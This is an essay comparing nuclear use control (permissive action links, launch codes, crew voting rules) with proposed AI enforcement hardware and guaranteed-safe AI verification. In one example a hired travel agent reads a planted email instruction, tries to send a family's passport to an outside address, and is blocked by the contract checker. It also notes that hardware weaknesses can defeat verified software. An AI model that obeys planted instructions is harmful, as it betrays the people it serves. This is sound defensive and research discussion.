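# Checking who gives an order and checking what is ordered: nuclear use control and AI enforcement hardware

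## Authority checks and content checks

Nuclear use control is the set of devices and procedures that let a government use its nuclear weapons when it decides to, and that prevent or delay use by anyone else. The best-known American device of this kind is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed hardware that carries out an action only if it meets a written safety rule. Both can stop a command from being carried out, but they test different things. A PAL performs an authority check, which tests whether a command comes from someone entitled to give it. Hardware that enforces a safety rule performs a content check, which tests whether the commanded action meets a stated standard, whoever ordered it.

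An order can pass the authority check and fail the content check. Suppose a US president, correctly identified and using the right codes, orders a peacetime nuclear strike on a foreign city with no military target in it. That order is illegal. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once headed US Strategic Command (the command responsible for the country's nuclear forces), told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that a presidential order to use nuclear weapons must be legal and that the military has to refuse an illegal one, according to PBS's *Congress questions commander in chief's sole nuclear authority*. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) finds that the US system is strong against accidental and unauthorized launches, but that stopping an illegal or mistaken launch depends on officers who know the law and will stand firm against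 the president.

### Four questions about an order

Anyone who receives such an order might ask whether it is authentic, whether its sender is entitled to give it, whether the action is lawful, and whether the action is wise. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the next.

Authentication shows that a message came from its claimed sender and that nobody has altered it, but not that what it says is true. In February 1971, an employee at the national warning center made a mistake during a routine test and sent a false alarm to American radio and television stations over a special teletype network. The message announced an emergency notification "directed by the President" and ordered normal broadcasting to stop. It carried the code word "hatefulness", which, as Blakemore recounts for History.com, matched the word that broadcasters held for that day. Scores of stations announced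 the emergency, according to Time magazine. One Indiana host, whose words the radio station 92.9 NIN reproduces, told listeners that the notification had come "with the proper identification" and added, "We know nothing now." The message did come from the warning center, but no president had directed it and there was no emergency.

Confirming that a message is genuine does not establish that its sender is entitled to give the order. The Congressional Research Service reports that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's main military adviser, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. A launch order from Milley would therefore have been authentic but invalid. In practice, the proof of office is a code, which someone other than the president could obtain.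 US presidents carry a card, the "biscuit", whose code serves only to confirm that the caller is the president. When Ronald Reagan was in the hospital after the 1981 assassination attempt, the card went into the trash with his clothes, and the FBI later recovered it, Knight-Boyle writes.

Whether a strike is lawful depends on the strike itself, not on who orders it. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must serve a military necessity, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its objective. Kehler, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, treats legality and authority as separate conditions when he says that service members follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority."

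A lawful order may still be a terrible idea. The political scientist Peter Feaver, who testified at the same 2017 hearing, asks in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) whether the chain of command would recognize an authenticated order as also being legal, and separately whether the president would weigh the consequences wisely. Dumbacher observes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past reforms tried to keep rogue commanders from launching without authorization, while reformers today want to prevent an unwise first strike. Unlike the law, which is written down even if lawyers argue over it, wisdom has no text, so a content check can cover only the parts of it that someone has turned into rules.

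### What each check takes in

Authenticity and entitlement belong to the authority check. It is a function of two inputs, a message *m* and a key *k*:

authority(*m*, *k*) = pass if the code attached to *m* is the one that *k* requires, and fail otherwise.

The key might be a combination inside a lock, a card in a safe, or a number that verifies a digital signature. In each case, the check compares the two inputs or runs a fixed calculation on them, without using any facts about the target or the state of the war. People do need facts to decide who should hold the key, and again when the office changes hands, but they make those decisions outside the check. The designer can also make the check about as strict as they like. Each digit added to the code makes a blind guess ten times less likely to succeed.

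A content check takes a proposed action *a*, the state of the world *s*, and a specification *φ*, meaning a precise statement of the conditions that an action or system must satisfy:

content(*a*, *s*, *φ*) = pass if *φ* holds in every outcome that *a* could produce from *s*, and fail otherwise.

Every part of this is harder to supply than a key. A device has no direct access to *s*, only to sensor readings and reports, and if those are false, it can return the wrong answer even when its logic is flawless. Somebody has to write *φ*, and somebody has to have the right to change it. Checking "every outcome that *a* could produce" also requires a world model, which is a formal description of how actions change the world.

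The legal test of proportionality illustrates how hard it is to check the content of an order. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear policy official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million American civilians, but that the planner would have to show the lawyer that it would save them. A machine needs the code to confirm that the order came from the president, but to judge proportionality it would need to know where the Russian weapons are, how many of them the strike would destroy, and what Russia would have done without the strike.

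Content checks become practical when the relevant facts are few enough to write down. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a system for AI agents, programs that make bookings and payments on someone's behalf. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no recorded rating, and the system blocks the booking. Later the agent reads an email containing a planted instruction to send the passport to an outside address. It tries to comply, and the system blocks that too. An authority check would have found nothing wrong with either action, because the family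 had hired this agent and it was using the access it had received.

In this example, the state of the world is a short record of money committed, hotels booked and documents sent. A formula cannot determine whether a hotel is good, so the two parties agree in advance on an AI model to rate the hotels and treat its ratings as true. This is reasonable for arranging a holiday, but it is harder to imagine two governments, or even a president and a general, agreeing to treat a model's forecast of civilian deaths as true.

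Either check can pass while the other fails, so there are four possible cases. In the table, a nuclear example counts as compliant if the strike meets the law of armed conflict. The AI examples use the travel contract from Ciliberto and colleagues and add a person who has no part in it.

| | Compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | Nuclear: the president orders a strike that is necessary, discriminate and proportionate.<br>AI: the hired agent books a hotel rated 8, within the budget. | Nuclear: the president orders a strike on a city with no military target.<br>AI: the hired agent tries to send the passport to the address in the planted email. |
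| **Not authorized** | Nuclear: a commander with no order fires at a military target that such a strike could lawfully hit.<br>AI: an outsider with no access tries to book the hotel rated 8, within the budget. | Nuclear: a thief tries to set off a stolen weapon in a city.<br>AI: an outsider with no access tries to send the passport to a stranger. |

A PAL protects against the cases in the bottom row, but not against an unlawful order from the president. The commander's case shows that even a good content check would not make the lock unnecessary, because a device that checked only the target would allow this launch.

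### Always and never

American nuclear weapon designers follow the always/never rule, under which a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook, requires that the weapon always detonate on its intended target "when authorized by the President", and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Both halves of the rule therefore depend on presidential authorization. This wording does not require the order to be lawful or sane, so an unlawful order from the president falls under "always".

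That sentence is better evidence of what the engineers are trying to build than of what the law requires. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *2020 Nuclear Matters Handbook* describes the handbook as unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive", and the handbook's phrasing does not relieve any officer of the duty to refuse an illegal order. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* definition makes the same distinction between timely authorized use and unauthorized detonation.

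The two halves of the rule also conflict, which Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. An enemy who believes a first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early, so the weapons have to remain usable even after a devastating attack. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilization. Giving lower-ranking commanders launch authority in advance helps with "always" but makes "never" harder to guarantee.

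A content check inside the weapon would add one more way for a valid order to fail, making the "always" requirement harder to meet. How much that matters depends on what happens after a wrong refusal. When the travel system of Ciliberto and colleagues rejects a request, the agent gets an error message and can repair its proof or pick another hotel. A president with less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles may not get a second attempt.

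### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is the research program that tries to build content checks for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a family of approaches, some of them older, that share three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check the system or its output against the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that other people can audit. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it. The world model is necessary because harm depends on outcomes, and without one a verifier can only compare a system's inputs with its outputs. For a machine that synthesizes DNA, for instance,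 the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens, and the world model would relate molecular structure to disease. Any guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, behavior that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent.

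Much of the case for putting these checks in hardware comes from *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues for safety rules that hold even against an AI that is smarter than its makers and hostile to them. The proposal, called provable contracts, relies on the fact that a proof can be extremely hard to find but easy to check. One proof checker the paper cites is only 300 lines of code. A simple, trusted device could therefore enforce rules on a far more capable system by requiring that system to find the proof.

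Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that a developer's safety training does little once a model is public. Outsiders leaked one Meta language model's weights, the numbers that make it work, within a week of its release to researchers. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain and run it, but they still need powerful chips, so a rule could still be enforced through the chips. This argument holds only if nearly all powerful chips have the check, so Tegmark and Omohundro want governments to require it of every provider.

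Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that attackers have broken into formally verified software by exploiting physical weaknesses in the machines running it, so a guarantee that covers only the software can fail. They take this as a reason to extend the proofs to the hardware, but it is equally a reason to expect attackers to target the hardware.

The word "compliant" can blur the distinction between the two checks. Tegmark and Omohundro use "provably compliant hardware" to describe both a lock that opens only for the correct key and a plane that will not fly into buildings. The lock needs a key to compare against, while the plane needs its own position, the positions of the buildings, and a prediction of where its present course will take it.

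## What the weapon checks: code, intent signal and flight path

To detonate, a modern American warhead with a permissive action link needs the right code, a signal showing that a person acted deliberately, and another signal that it should receive only if it is flying as expected. The code is for use control, while the two signals are for safety, which in this field mostly means preventing accidents. Only the flight signal depends on what is physically happening to the weapon, so it is the closest the hardware comes to checking what is ordered.

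### How a permissive action link works

To unlock a PAL, the crew must get the code from whoever holds it, which may be a distant headquarters, and enter it. With early models, they plugged a portable unit into the weapon to do this. Some later models also accept the code from the aircraft's cockpit. The PAL compares the entry with a code that technicians set beforehand and enables the arming circuit if the two match.

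*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes both use control devices and safety devices as switches in the arming circuit that are normally open. The correct code closes one of these switches, but this does not fire the weapon, because the others stay open until their own conditions are met. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades and was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical systems of American warheads.

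This works only if every route to a detonation runs through the switch. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) draws the same lesson for access control in general, which is to find the one path that every use has to take and block it.

A wrong entry leaves the circuit open. Later models also limit the number of tries, and Bellovin reports that too many wrong codes will permanently disable the weapon. Someone who guesses *t* different codes at random has a *t*/10ᵈ chance of finding a *d*-digit code. With a hypothetical limit of five tries, the chance would be 1 in 2,000 for four digits, 1 in 200,000 for six, and 1 in 200 billion for twelve. But a tired crew that mistypes a valid code also uses up tries, so the limit strengthens "never" and slightly weakens "always".

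A PAL checks only whether the people at the weapon have the code, so a stolen code works as well as one sent with a presidential order. The president's card and the briefcase known as the football contain authorization codes rather than PAL codes, according to Bellovin, while air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. People authenticate the order before the PAL checks the code. A digital signature could tie a PAL code to its sender, but Bellovin found no sign that deployed PALs use the public-key cryptography this requires, and no known system of that kind is secure with keys as short as six or twelve digits. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government did not deploy it.

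Most of how a PAL works is secret. Bellovin found hints that it interrupts the supply of electrical energy to the detonators, perhaps by controlling one of the safety switches described below, and also considered whether it decrypts signals or program code that the weapon needs. These are guesses, and Bellovin still knew nothing definite after a good deal of library work and several requests for declassified documents. Much more is publicly known about what crews enter and what happens after a wrong entry.

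### From combination locks to Category F

The government labels different generations of PALs with letters. The table follows the list in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), an unofficial reference that has no entry for Category E.

| Type | Device | Codes | After repeated wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | Mechanical combination lock | One combination | Nothing listed |
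| A | Electromechanical switch | One, of 4 digits | Nothing listed |
| B | Coded switch that works from the ground or the aircraft | One, of 4 digits | Lockout until reset, in a later version |
| C | Coded switch | One, of 6 digits | Lockout |
| D | Coded switch | Several, of 6 digits | Lockout |
| F | Coded switch | Several, of 12 digits | Lockout |

The mechanical locks began as a stopgap. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described the plan for them in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed the weapons, recommended an electromechanical lock for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles if the government wanted a crash program. For certain bombs that could not easily take one, its plan included a temporary combination lock covering the socket for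 the arming plug. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, according to Bellovin. The newest model has a microprocessor, though it may also contain a mechanical part.

The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes coded switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls exercised over nuclear weapon employment". That description suits the early types, which had only one function. But Category D, first designed for the Lance missile, accepted six different codes, any of which would allow arming. Since many weapons could share a code, a headquarters could unlock one group with a single transmission while the others stayed locked.

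Later PALs also respond to codes that do not arm the weapon. Bellovin lists codes for disarming, testing and rekeying. A training code lets a crew practice and get a useful response while the weapon stays locked, and other codes disable the weapon. A single source, the *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (1984), an unofficial reference by Thomas Cochran, William Arkin and Milton Hoenig, suggests that on some weapons a code could also select the yield, meaning the size of the explosion.

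With several codes, the lock no longer gives a plain pass or fail. It holds a list of codes *k*₁, *k*₂, … and an operation *o*₁, *o*₂, … for each:

lock(*m*) = *o*ᵢ if *m* matches *k*ᵢ, and nothing if *m* matches no code.

A president who wanted to release only the short-range missiles in one sector could therefore have the hardware enforce that limit. This gives the president more control, but the lock still does not check the content of the order, because the limit comes entirely from the person who chose which code to send. The lock contains no rule about which group or yield would suit a given target, and the code for a group works the same way whether the missiles are aimed at a tank column or a town.

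### The threats of 1962

By 1960 the United States was stationing nuclear weapons across Europe and had assigned some to allied units while keeping legal custody. According to Stevens, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons program for Congress, visited in December 1960 and came away critical of how this custody worked in practice. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist at Los Alamos, traveled with the committee as its scientific adviser. Two Sandia engineers had briefed him on a coded switch earlier that year, and after the trip he saw that it could help with the custody problem.

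Officials were worried about American forces as well as allies, so Bellovin's 2004 talk may be too simple in naming the allies as the original motive for PALs. In the Department of State's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, Stern, a defense official, traced the permissive link to concern about command and control in the United States and proposed applying the same principles in Europe. In the same conversation, Wiesner mentioned a four-hour communication delay, which is a serious objection to any lock whose code has to come from far away. By August, Kennedy wanted "urgent attention" to stronger control over nuclear weapons in NATO, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

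The armed services resisted the locks. Some of the official studies in 1961 recommended no hardware, on the view that guards were enough. Stevens writes that the services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", though Bellovin gives the original word as "prohibited". According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could move locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

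On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, choosing the most expensive of five options Wiesner had laid out for putting locks on nuclear weapons. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missile warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft that stood ready for quick takeoff. The one Kennedy chose, at $23.4 million, covered every nuclear weapon dispersed to the European theater, including those that American forces held.

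Wiesner also listed what a permissive link might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- safeguarding weapons against "an individual psychotic";
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- making sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

Wiesner thought existing measures partly met the first aim, and that the last would need further work on weapons that destroy themselves when someone tampers with them.

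All four aims concern use without American authorization. None covers a lawful president who gives a terrible order. Wiesner may have omitted this case out of tact, since he was writing to a president at that president's request, but the lock also could not restrain a president, because its code comes from the top of the chain of command.

The lock also does not determine who holds the code, so the same hardware could enforce tight presidential control or almost none. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, and that the American officer guarding the weapon could have it if circumstances required, which would make the weapon as ready for use as it was without a lock. He called this a problem of communication and management.

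### Competent authority and the code of eight zeros

The military's written rules have the same emphasis as Wiesner's list. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets out four surety standards, covering accidents, deliberate acts, inadvertent acts and physical security. The second, on deliberate acts, requires measures to prevent anyone from arming, launching or releasing a nuclear weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Stevens quotes the same exception from the original directive of June 1960, so the wording is older than the PAL and has outlasted most of the weapons it first covered.

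"Competent" here means entitled to give the order, regardless of the person's judgment or sobriety, and the standard has no clause about the target. The manual treats this requirement as close to absolute. Units may depart from the safety rules in an emergency, but even then they may not expend a weapon without "a valid, properly authenticated nuclear control order".

The manual has one rule about whether people act correctly. At least two authorized people must be present for any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise, and they must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. Humans can carry out this content check because a technical manual sets out the steps of each procedure. The rule covers how a crew handles a bomb but doesn't address whether anyone should drop it.

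An authority check also depends on who knows the key, as a long-running dispute over American land-based missiles shows. Kennedy's order covered only Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on Minuteman, the main domestic missile, until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles eventually got coded controls, but according to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, the launch code was 00000000 for years. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

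People who accept the story disagree about the motive. On a cryptography mailing list in November 2025, one participant attributed the zeros to generals' distrust of a complicated system, and another to the overriding need to keep the missiles available. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, replied that much of the resistance to the locks was political, because senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal and took the order as an insult to the military. Bellovin adds that the codes on domestic missiles guarded against misbehavior by the officers in the launch centers, since senior officers had access to the codes, and that real codes came into use after Blair went to Congress. Bellovin was summarizing earlier research and offered no new document, so these remarks do not settle whether the story is true.

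If it is true, the lock was installed and working but checked almost nothing, because every crew knew the code. It could still show that somebody had entered a number on purpose, but American warheads have a separate device for that.

### A signal of human intent

The parts of a modern warhead that can cause a detonation sit inside a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy, such as a lightning strike. Power and signals can enter only through safety switches called strong links, each of which isolates the firing system until it receives one specific signal pattern. Each firing set has two strong links with different patterns, so that a flaw in one doesn't disable the other. One responds to the signal for human intent, and the other to the signal for the expected flight.

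The warhead also has weak links, parts that it needs in order to detonate but that fail early in a fire or a crash. Heat should destroy a weak link before it destroys a strong link, so that the warhead can no longer detonate.

The intent signal is a pattern of long and short electrical pulses. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the weapon cannot store this pattern and a person has to enter it, so no fault inside the weapon can supply it. Bellovin describes the signal as 24 bits long, with a receiver that locks up after a single wrong bit. Random noise would match on its first attempt about once in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) cases. Electrical noise in a burning aircraft is not perfectly random, however, so engineers also check that each pattern is unlike naturally occurring signals.

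Bellovin points out that the correct pattern for the intent signal is unclassified. It doesn't need to be secret, as a lock's code would, because the signal protects against lightning and short circuits, not people. An older device had a similar purpose. Stevens writes that in 1959 bombers began to carry what crews called the War-Peace Switch, which required a second crew member to affirm the intent to release a bomb.

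"Intent" here therefore means only that an act is deliberate rather than accidental. The signal is a check on the earlier question of whether there is a command at all. It does not check authority, since a president, a thief and a deranged officer can all act deliberately, and it does not check the content of the command.

The safety limits for American warheads are part of the same effort to prevent accidents. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For an arsenal of 4,000 weapons, the first limit means at most about a four-in-a-million chance that any of them will ever detonate through a fault in normal conditions. Meeting the accident requirement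 depends heavily on having two strong links that fail independently. If each failed in one accident in a thousand, both would fail in one accident in a million, but this calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can defeat both.

Under the Department of Defense's manual, these figures apply only to detonations caused by malfunctioning components when nobody has sent the relevant signals. The limits are looser once someone has. Between a missile's launch and its warhead's final arming signal, the limit is one in ten thousand. For a bomb that has received its pre-arming signal, the limit on a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft is one in a thousand. Once every correct signal has arrived, a detonation no longer counts as a failure, regardless of who gave the order or where the weapon is going.

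The "one in a billion" figure therefore doesn't measure the risk that the United States will use a nuclear weapon wrongly. Nobody has a comparable figure for orders that are valid but unlawful or mistaken, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one. Engineers can burn and drop components to learn how they fail, but no similar test can measure how often a president would make a bad decision in a crisis. Even for the weapons, Stevens writes, the groups that review whole systems, including their crews and procedures, largely gave up probabilities in favor of qualitative judgment.

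### The flight path as a content check

The other strong link depends on the flight. A missile warhead accelerates hard at launch, coasts, and slows down as it reenters the atmosphere, while a bomb has its own characteristic fall. Sensors in the weapon measure properties such as acceleration and pressure. If the readings come in the expected order and within the expected ranges, a subsystem sends the strong link its pattern. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, any deviation from a ballistic missile's predictable path will incapacitate the weapon.

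Stevens worked on the first of these sensors. In January 1958, an Air Force group studying the safety of a new missile warhead concluded that someone with the right knowledge could set it off deliberately, and proposed relying on guards. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia supervisor, wanted more than guards and added switches that would close only in flight. His team was thinking mostly of honest mistakes by American troops. A visiting laboratory director had seen a technician probing a warhead's connector with an electrical meter. Sandia came to call the devices "goof-proofers", and the Air Force disliked the implication that its troops made mistakes.

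The Army had a better objection to the first design, in which the switches closed as the warhead slowed down on re-entry. An officer argued that this could interfere with the weapon just when it had to work. Peurifoy and colleagues turned the switches around so that they closed during launch, an earlier and less critical part of the flight. This reduced the risk that the content check posed to "always."

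This can be called a content check because the sensor's reading does not depend on who gave the order. If someone steals a warhead and drives it into a city, the strong link stays open even if the thief has the code, because the warhead has never been launched. In the earlier formula, the specification *φ* is a set of ranges for a few measurements, and the state *s* is the sensor readings.

This is possible partly because every legitimate use of a given missile warhead involves roughly the same kind of flight, so nobody has to revise the rule in the field. The weapon can also measure its own flight, without reports from anyone else. The flight is hard to fake, since the long, hard push of a launch normally takes a rocket. The check also needs no forecast, because it tests what has already happened to the weapon. Engineers used a model of the flight once, at the design stage, and the weapon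 carries only the result.

The same features limit what the sensor can check. It can show only that the weapon is being delivered in the normal way, which is true of every deliberate strike, lawful or not. Two missiles fired over the same distance, one at an air base and the other at the city beside it, go through nearly the same accelerations, so the sensor would pass both. It would also pass a missile that a commander launched without orders.

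Checking the flight path cannot always establish that a bomb was released deliberately. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from it. Stevens writes that one came down under its parachute with little damage, the other broke apart on the ground, and neither exploded. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much of the same descent as one that a crew drops on purpose, so the fall is no evidence that anybody meant to release it. This is a good reason to require a separate signal of intent.

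### Weapons with no flight to sense

If the sensor depends on a fixed and distinctive flight, the method should fail for a weapon that does not fly. The United States had such weapons in its atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges that soldiers carried to a bridge or a mountain pass and left there. Carrying one to a bridge for a lawful purpose is physically no different from carrying it there for any other purpose. Stevens reports that Sandia could not use environmental sensors on these munitions because their deployment involved no unique environment.

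So Sandia used a code. Donald Wilkes, one of its engineers, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses substituted for the missing environment. Stevens calls them a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense", since the aim was still to prevent accidents. Agnew heard about this switch in 1960 and connected it with the custody problem in Europe. The PAL therefore descends from a safety device for weapons whose proper use had no physical signature that engineers could measure. They relied instead on a person to confirm the circumstances by sending a signal, and the question of who that person should be came soon afterward.

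Limits on place and time would fall somewhere between the missile warhead and the demolition charge. Suppose a government wants to give an ally portable anti-aircraft missiles that work only inside one region and only until a certain date. This rule is short and exact, and it restricts the action itself, so enforcing it would be a content check. But a launcher cannot measure its location as directly as a warhead measures its own acceleration. It has to rely on outside signals, such as those from navigation satellites, and on a clock that stays correct through months of storage. The permitted region is also a human choice, and it would have to change as the war moved. Someone would then need to send each launcher new limits, and the launcher would need to confirm that they came from someone entitled to set them, so the content check would depend on an authority check.

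## How a launch order is authenticated and who can judge its content

A weapon's locks open for an unlawful order as readily as for a lawful one, so anyone who wants to stop an unlawful launch has to act while people are still passing the order along. In the United States, the order starts in a conversation between the president and a few advisers and ends with crews who compare codes and turn keys. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, so there is little time to intervene.

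How much anyone can ask about a launch order depends on who started the conversation. At the November 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Feaver distinguished between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The military wakes the president because its sensors show an attack, so everyone on the line knows why they are discussing nuclear weapons, and they have only minutes. A president who wakes the military has to explain what is going on, and there is usually no incoming missile to set a deadline.

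### From the president to the crew

The table follows a launch order from the first warning to the crews. The timings come from Knight-Boyle and from Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). They are outside estimates, because the government keeps many of the details secret.

| Station | What people check | What they know | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning centers | Whether the sensors show a real attack | Satellite and radar data, intelligence reports | About 3 minutes for a first assessment |
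| Decision conference | No set test, though advisers may question the choice | The crisis, the options and their likely effects | Under 10 minutes during an attack, otherwise no fixed limit |
| Pentagon war room | The president's identity code | What they heard on the conference line | Seconds for the code, 1 or 2 minutes to send the order |
| Missile crew | Codes in the message against codes in a safe | The message | About 2 minutes to fire |
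| Submarine crew | The same | The message | About 15 minutes to fire |
| Bomber crew | The same | The message | About 8 hours of flight, once the aircraft is loaded |

People at the warning centers check whether a missile attack is really under way. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars later confirm the missile's track. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. But the radars may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its roughly thirty-minute flight, and a president might decide to launch before any radar data arrives.

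Some false alarms have come close to reaching a president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a night when he was told of 220 Soviet missiles in one call and 2,200 in a second. He was about to phone Carter when another call ended the alarm. A faulty computer chip had caused it.

If the warning looks real, officers bring in increasingly senior people until the president joins an emergency conference. If the president wants to discuss strike options, this becomes a nuclear decision conference, which an officer in the Pentagon's war room sets up and runs. The head of Strategic Command explains the options. Blair writes that this briefing may last only 30 seconds in some situations, and that the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Milley told Congress that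 the conference would authenticate the president's order and make sure the president was "fully informed" about its implications.

Nobody at the conference has to approve the president's choice. Blair says the secretary of defense has no role beyond giving advice if the president asks for it, although many people believe the secretary must confirm a launch order. The Congressional Research Service thinks the secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but this would verify only the order's source, and an officer in the war room could do it instead.

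Well-informed people can best discuss whether a strike is lawful or sensible at this stage, but few of them may take part. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, key advisers often did not get word in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

When the president chooses an option, officers in the war room ask for the code on the "biscuit". If the code is correct, they turn the decision into an emergency action message, the encoded message that carries a launch order to the forces. It is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the weapons, but not the president's reasons.

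Each crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card, and compares its codes with those in the message. A match proves less than it might seem to. According to Blair, only the war room and its backup command centers hold the codes in the launch message, and the president holds none of them. The crew therefore learns that the message came from a command center, and has to trust that somebody there checked the president's identity:

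president → *identity code* → war room → *sealed code* → crew

The officers in the war room are the only connection between these two separate authority checks. If they sent a message without a presidential order, it would still pass the crew's check against the sealed card, though procedures that stop any one person from acting alone make such a message unlikely.

After the codes match, a missile crew enters the number of the strike plan, which aims the missiles, and uses the unlock codes. At the set time, the two officers turn their keys together. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Blair writes that if the order arrived without an earlier rise in the alert level, the submarine would surface to confirm that the order was valid. The crew would be using some knowledge of the outside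 world, since an unexpected order is suspicious, but only to judge whether the order was real, so an unlawful order that really came from the president would pass this second check too.

### Two votes out of five

Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote, and two votes are enough to launch. As Knight-Boyle points out, six of the ten officers could therefore refuse without preventing a launch.

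In general, if a squadron has *n* crews and needs *k* votes:

crews needed to launch = *k*

crews needed to block a launch = *n* − *k* + 1

If two votes from five crews are enough to launch, four crews must refuse in order to stop a launch. The number of votes needed to launch and the number of refusals needed to block always add up to one more than the number of crews, so requiring more votes makes it harder for rogue crews to launch but easier for other crews to block a launch. If the rule required four votes, two crews could stop an unlawful order, but an enemy could also prevent a launch by destroying any two of the squadron's launch centers. The two-vote rule favors the "always" side of the always/never dilemma while still preventing a single crew from starting a war.

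Suppose each crew had a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of the five would refuse is

5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00046,

or about 1 in 2,200. Even if each crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, the launch would go ahead about 81 percent of the time. Real crews would not decide independently, because they all receive the same message, and a message that looked wrong to one crew might look wrong to all of them. But an unlawful order looks the same as a lawful one: a plan number, a time and some codes.

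A crew that refuses also affects the count in the same way as a crew killed in an attack, because its vote is missing in both cases. The designers wanted the force to work despite missing crews. If none of the launch centers can act, an aircraft can launch the missiles.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to become a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The codes used to authenticate a launch order could not verify the president's sanity.

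The Air Force removed Hering from the training and moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed. The Air Force told a board of inquiry that a launch officer did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful, and Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, he later became a truck driver.

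The Air Force treated a reasonable question harshly, but it was right about how the system works. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in launch control centers, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he had no way to know whether his target was legal and relied on people above him. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense who testified beside him, said the system should protect a 23-year-old lieutenant from having to make such a grave decision. Feaver added that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command from competent authority.

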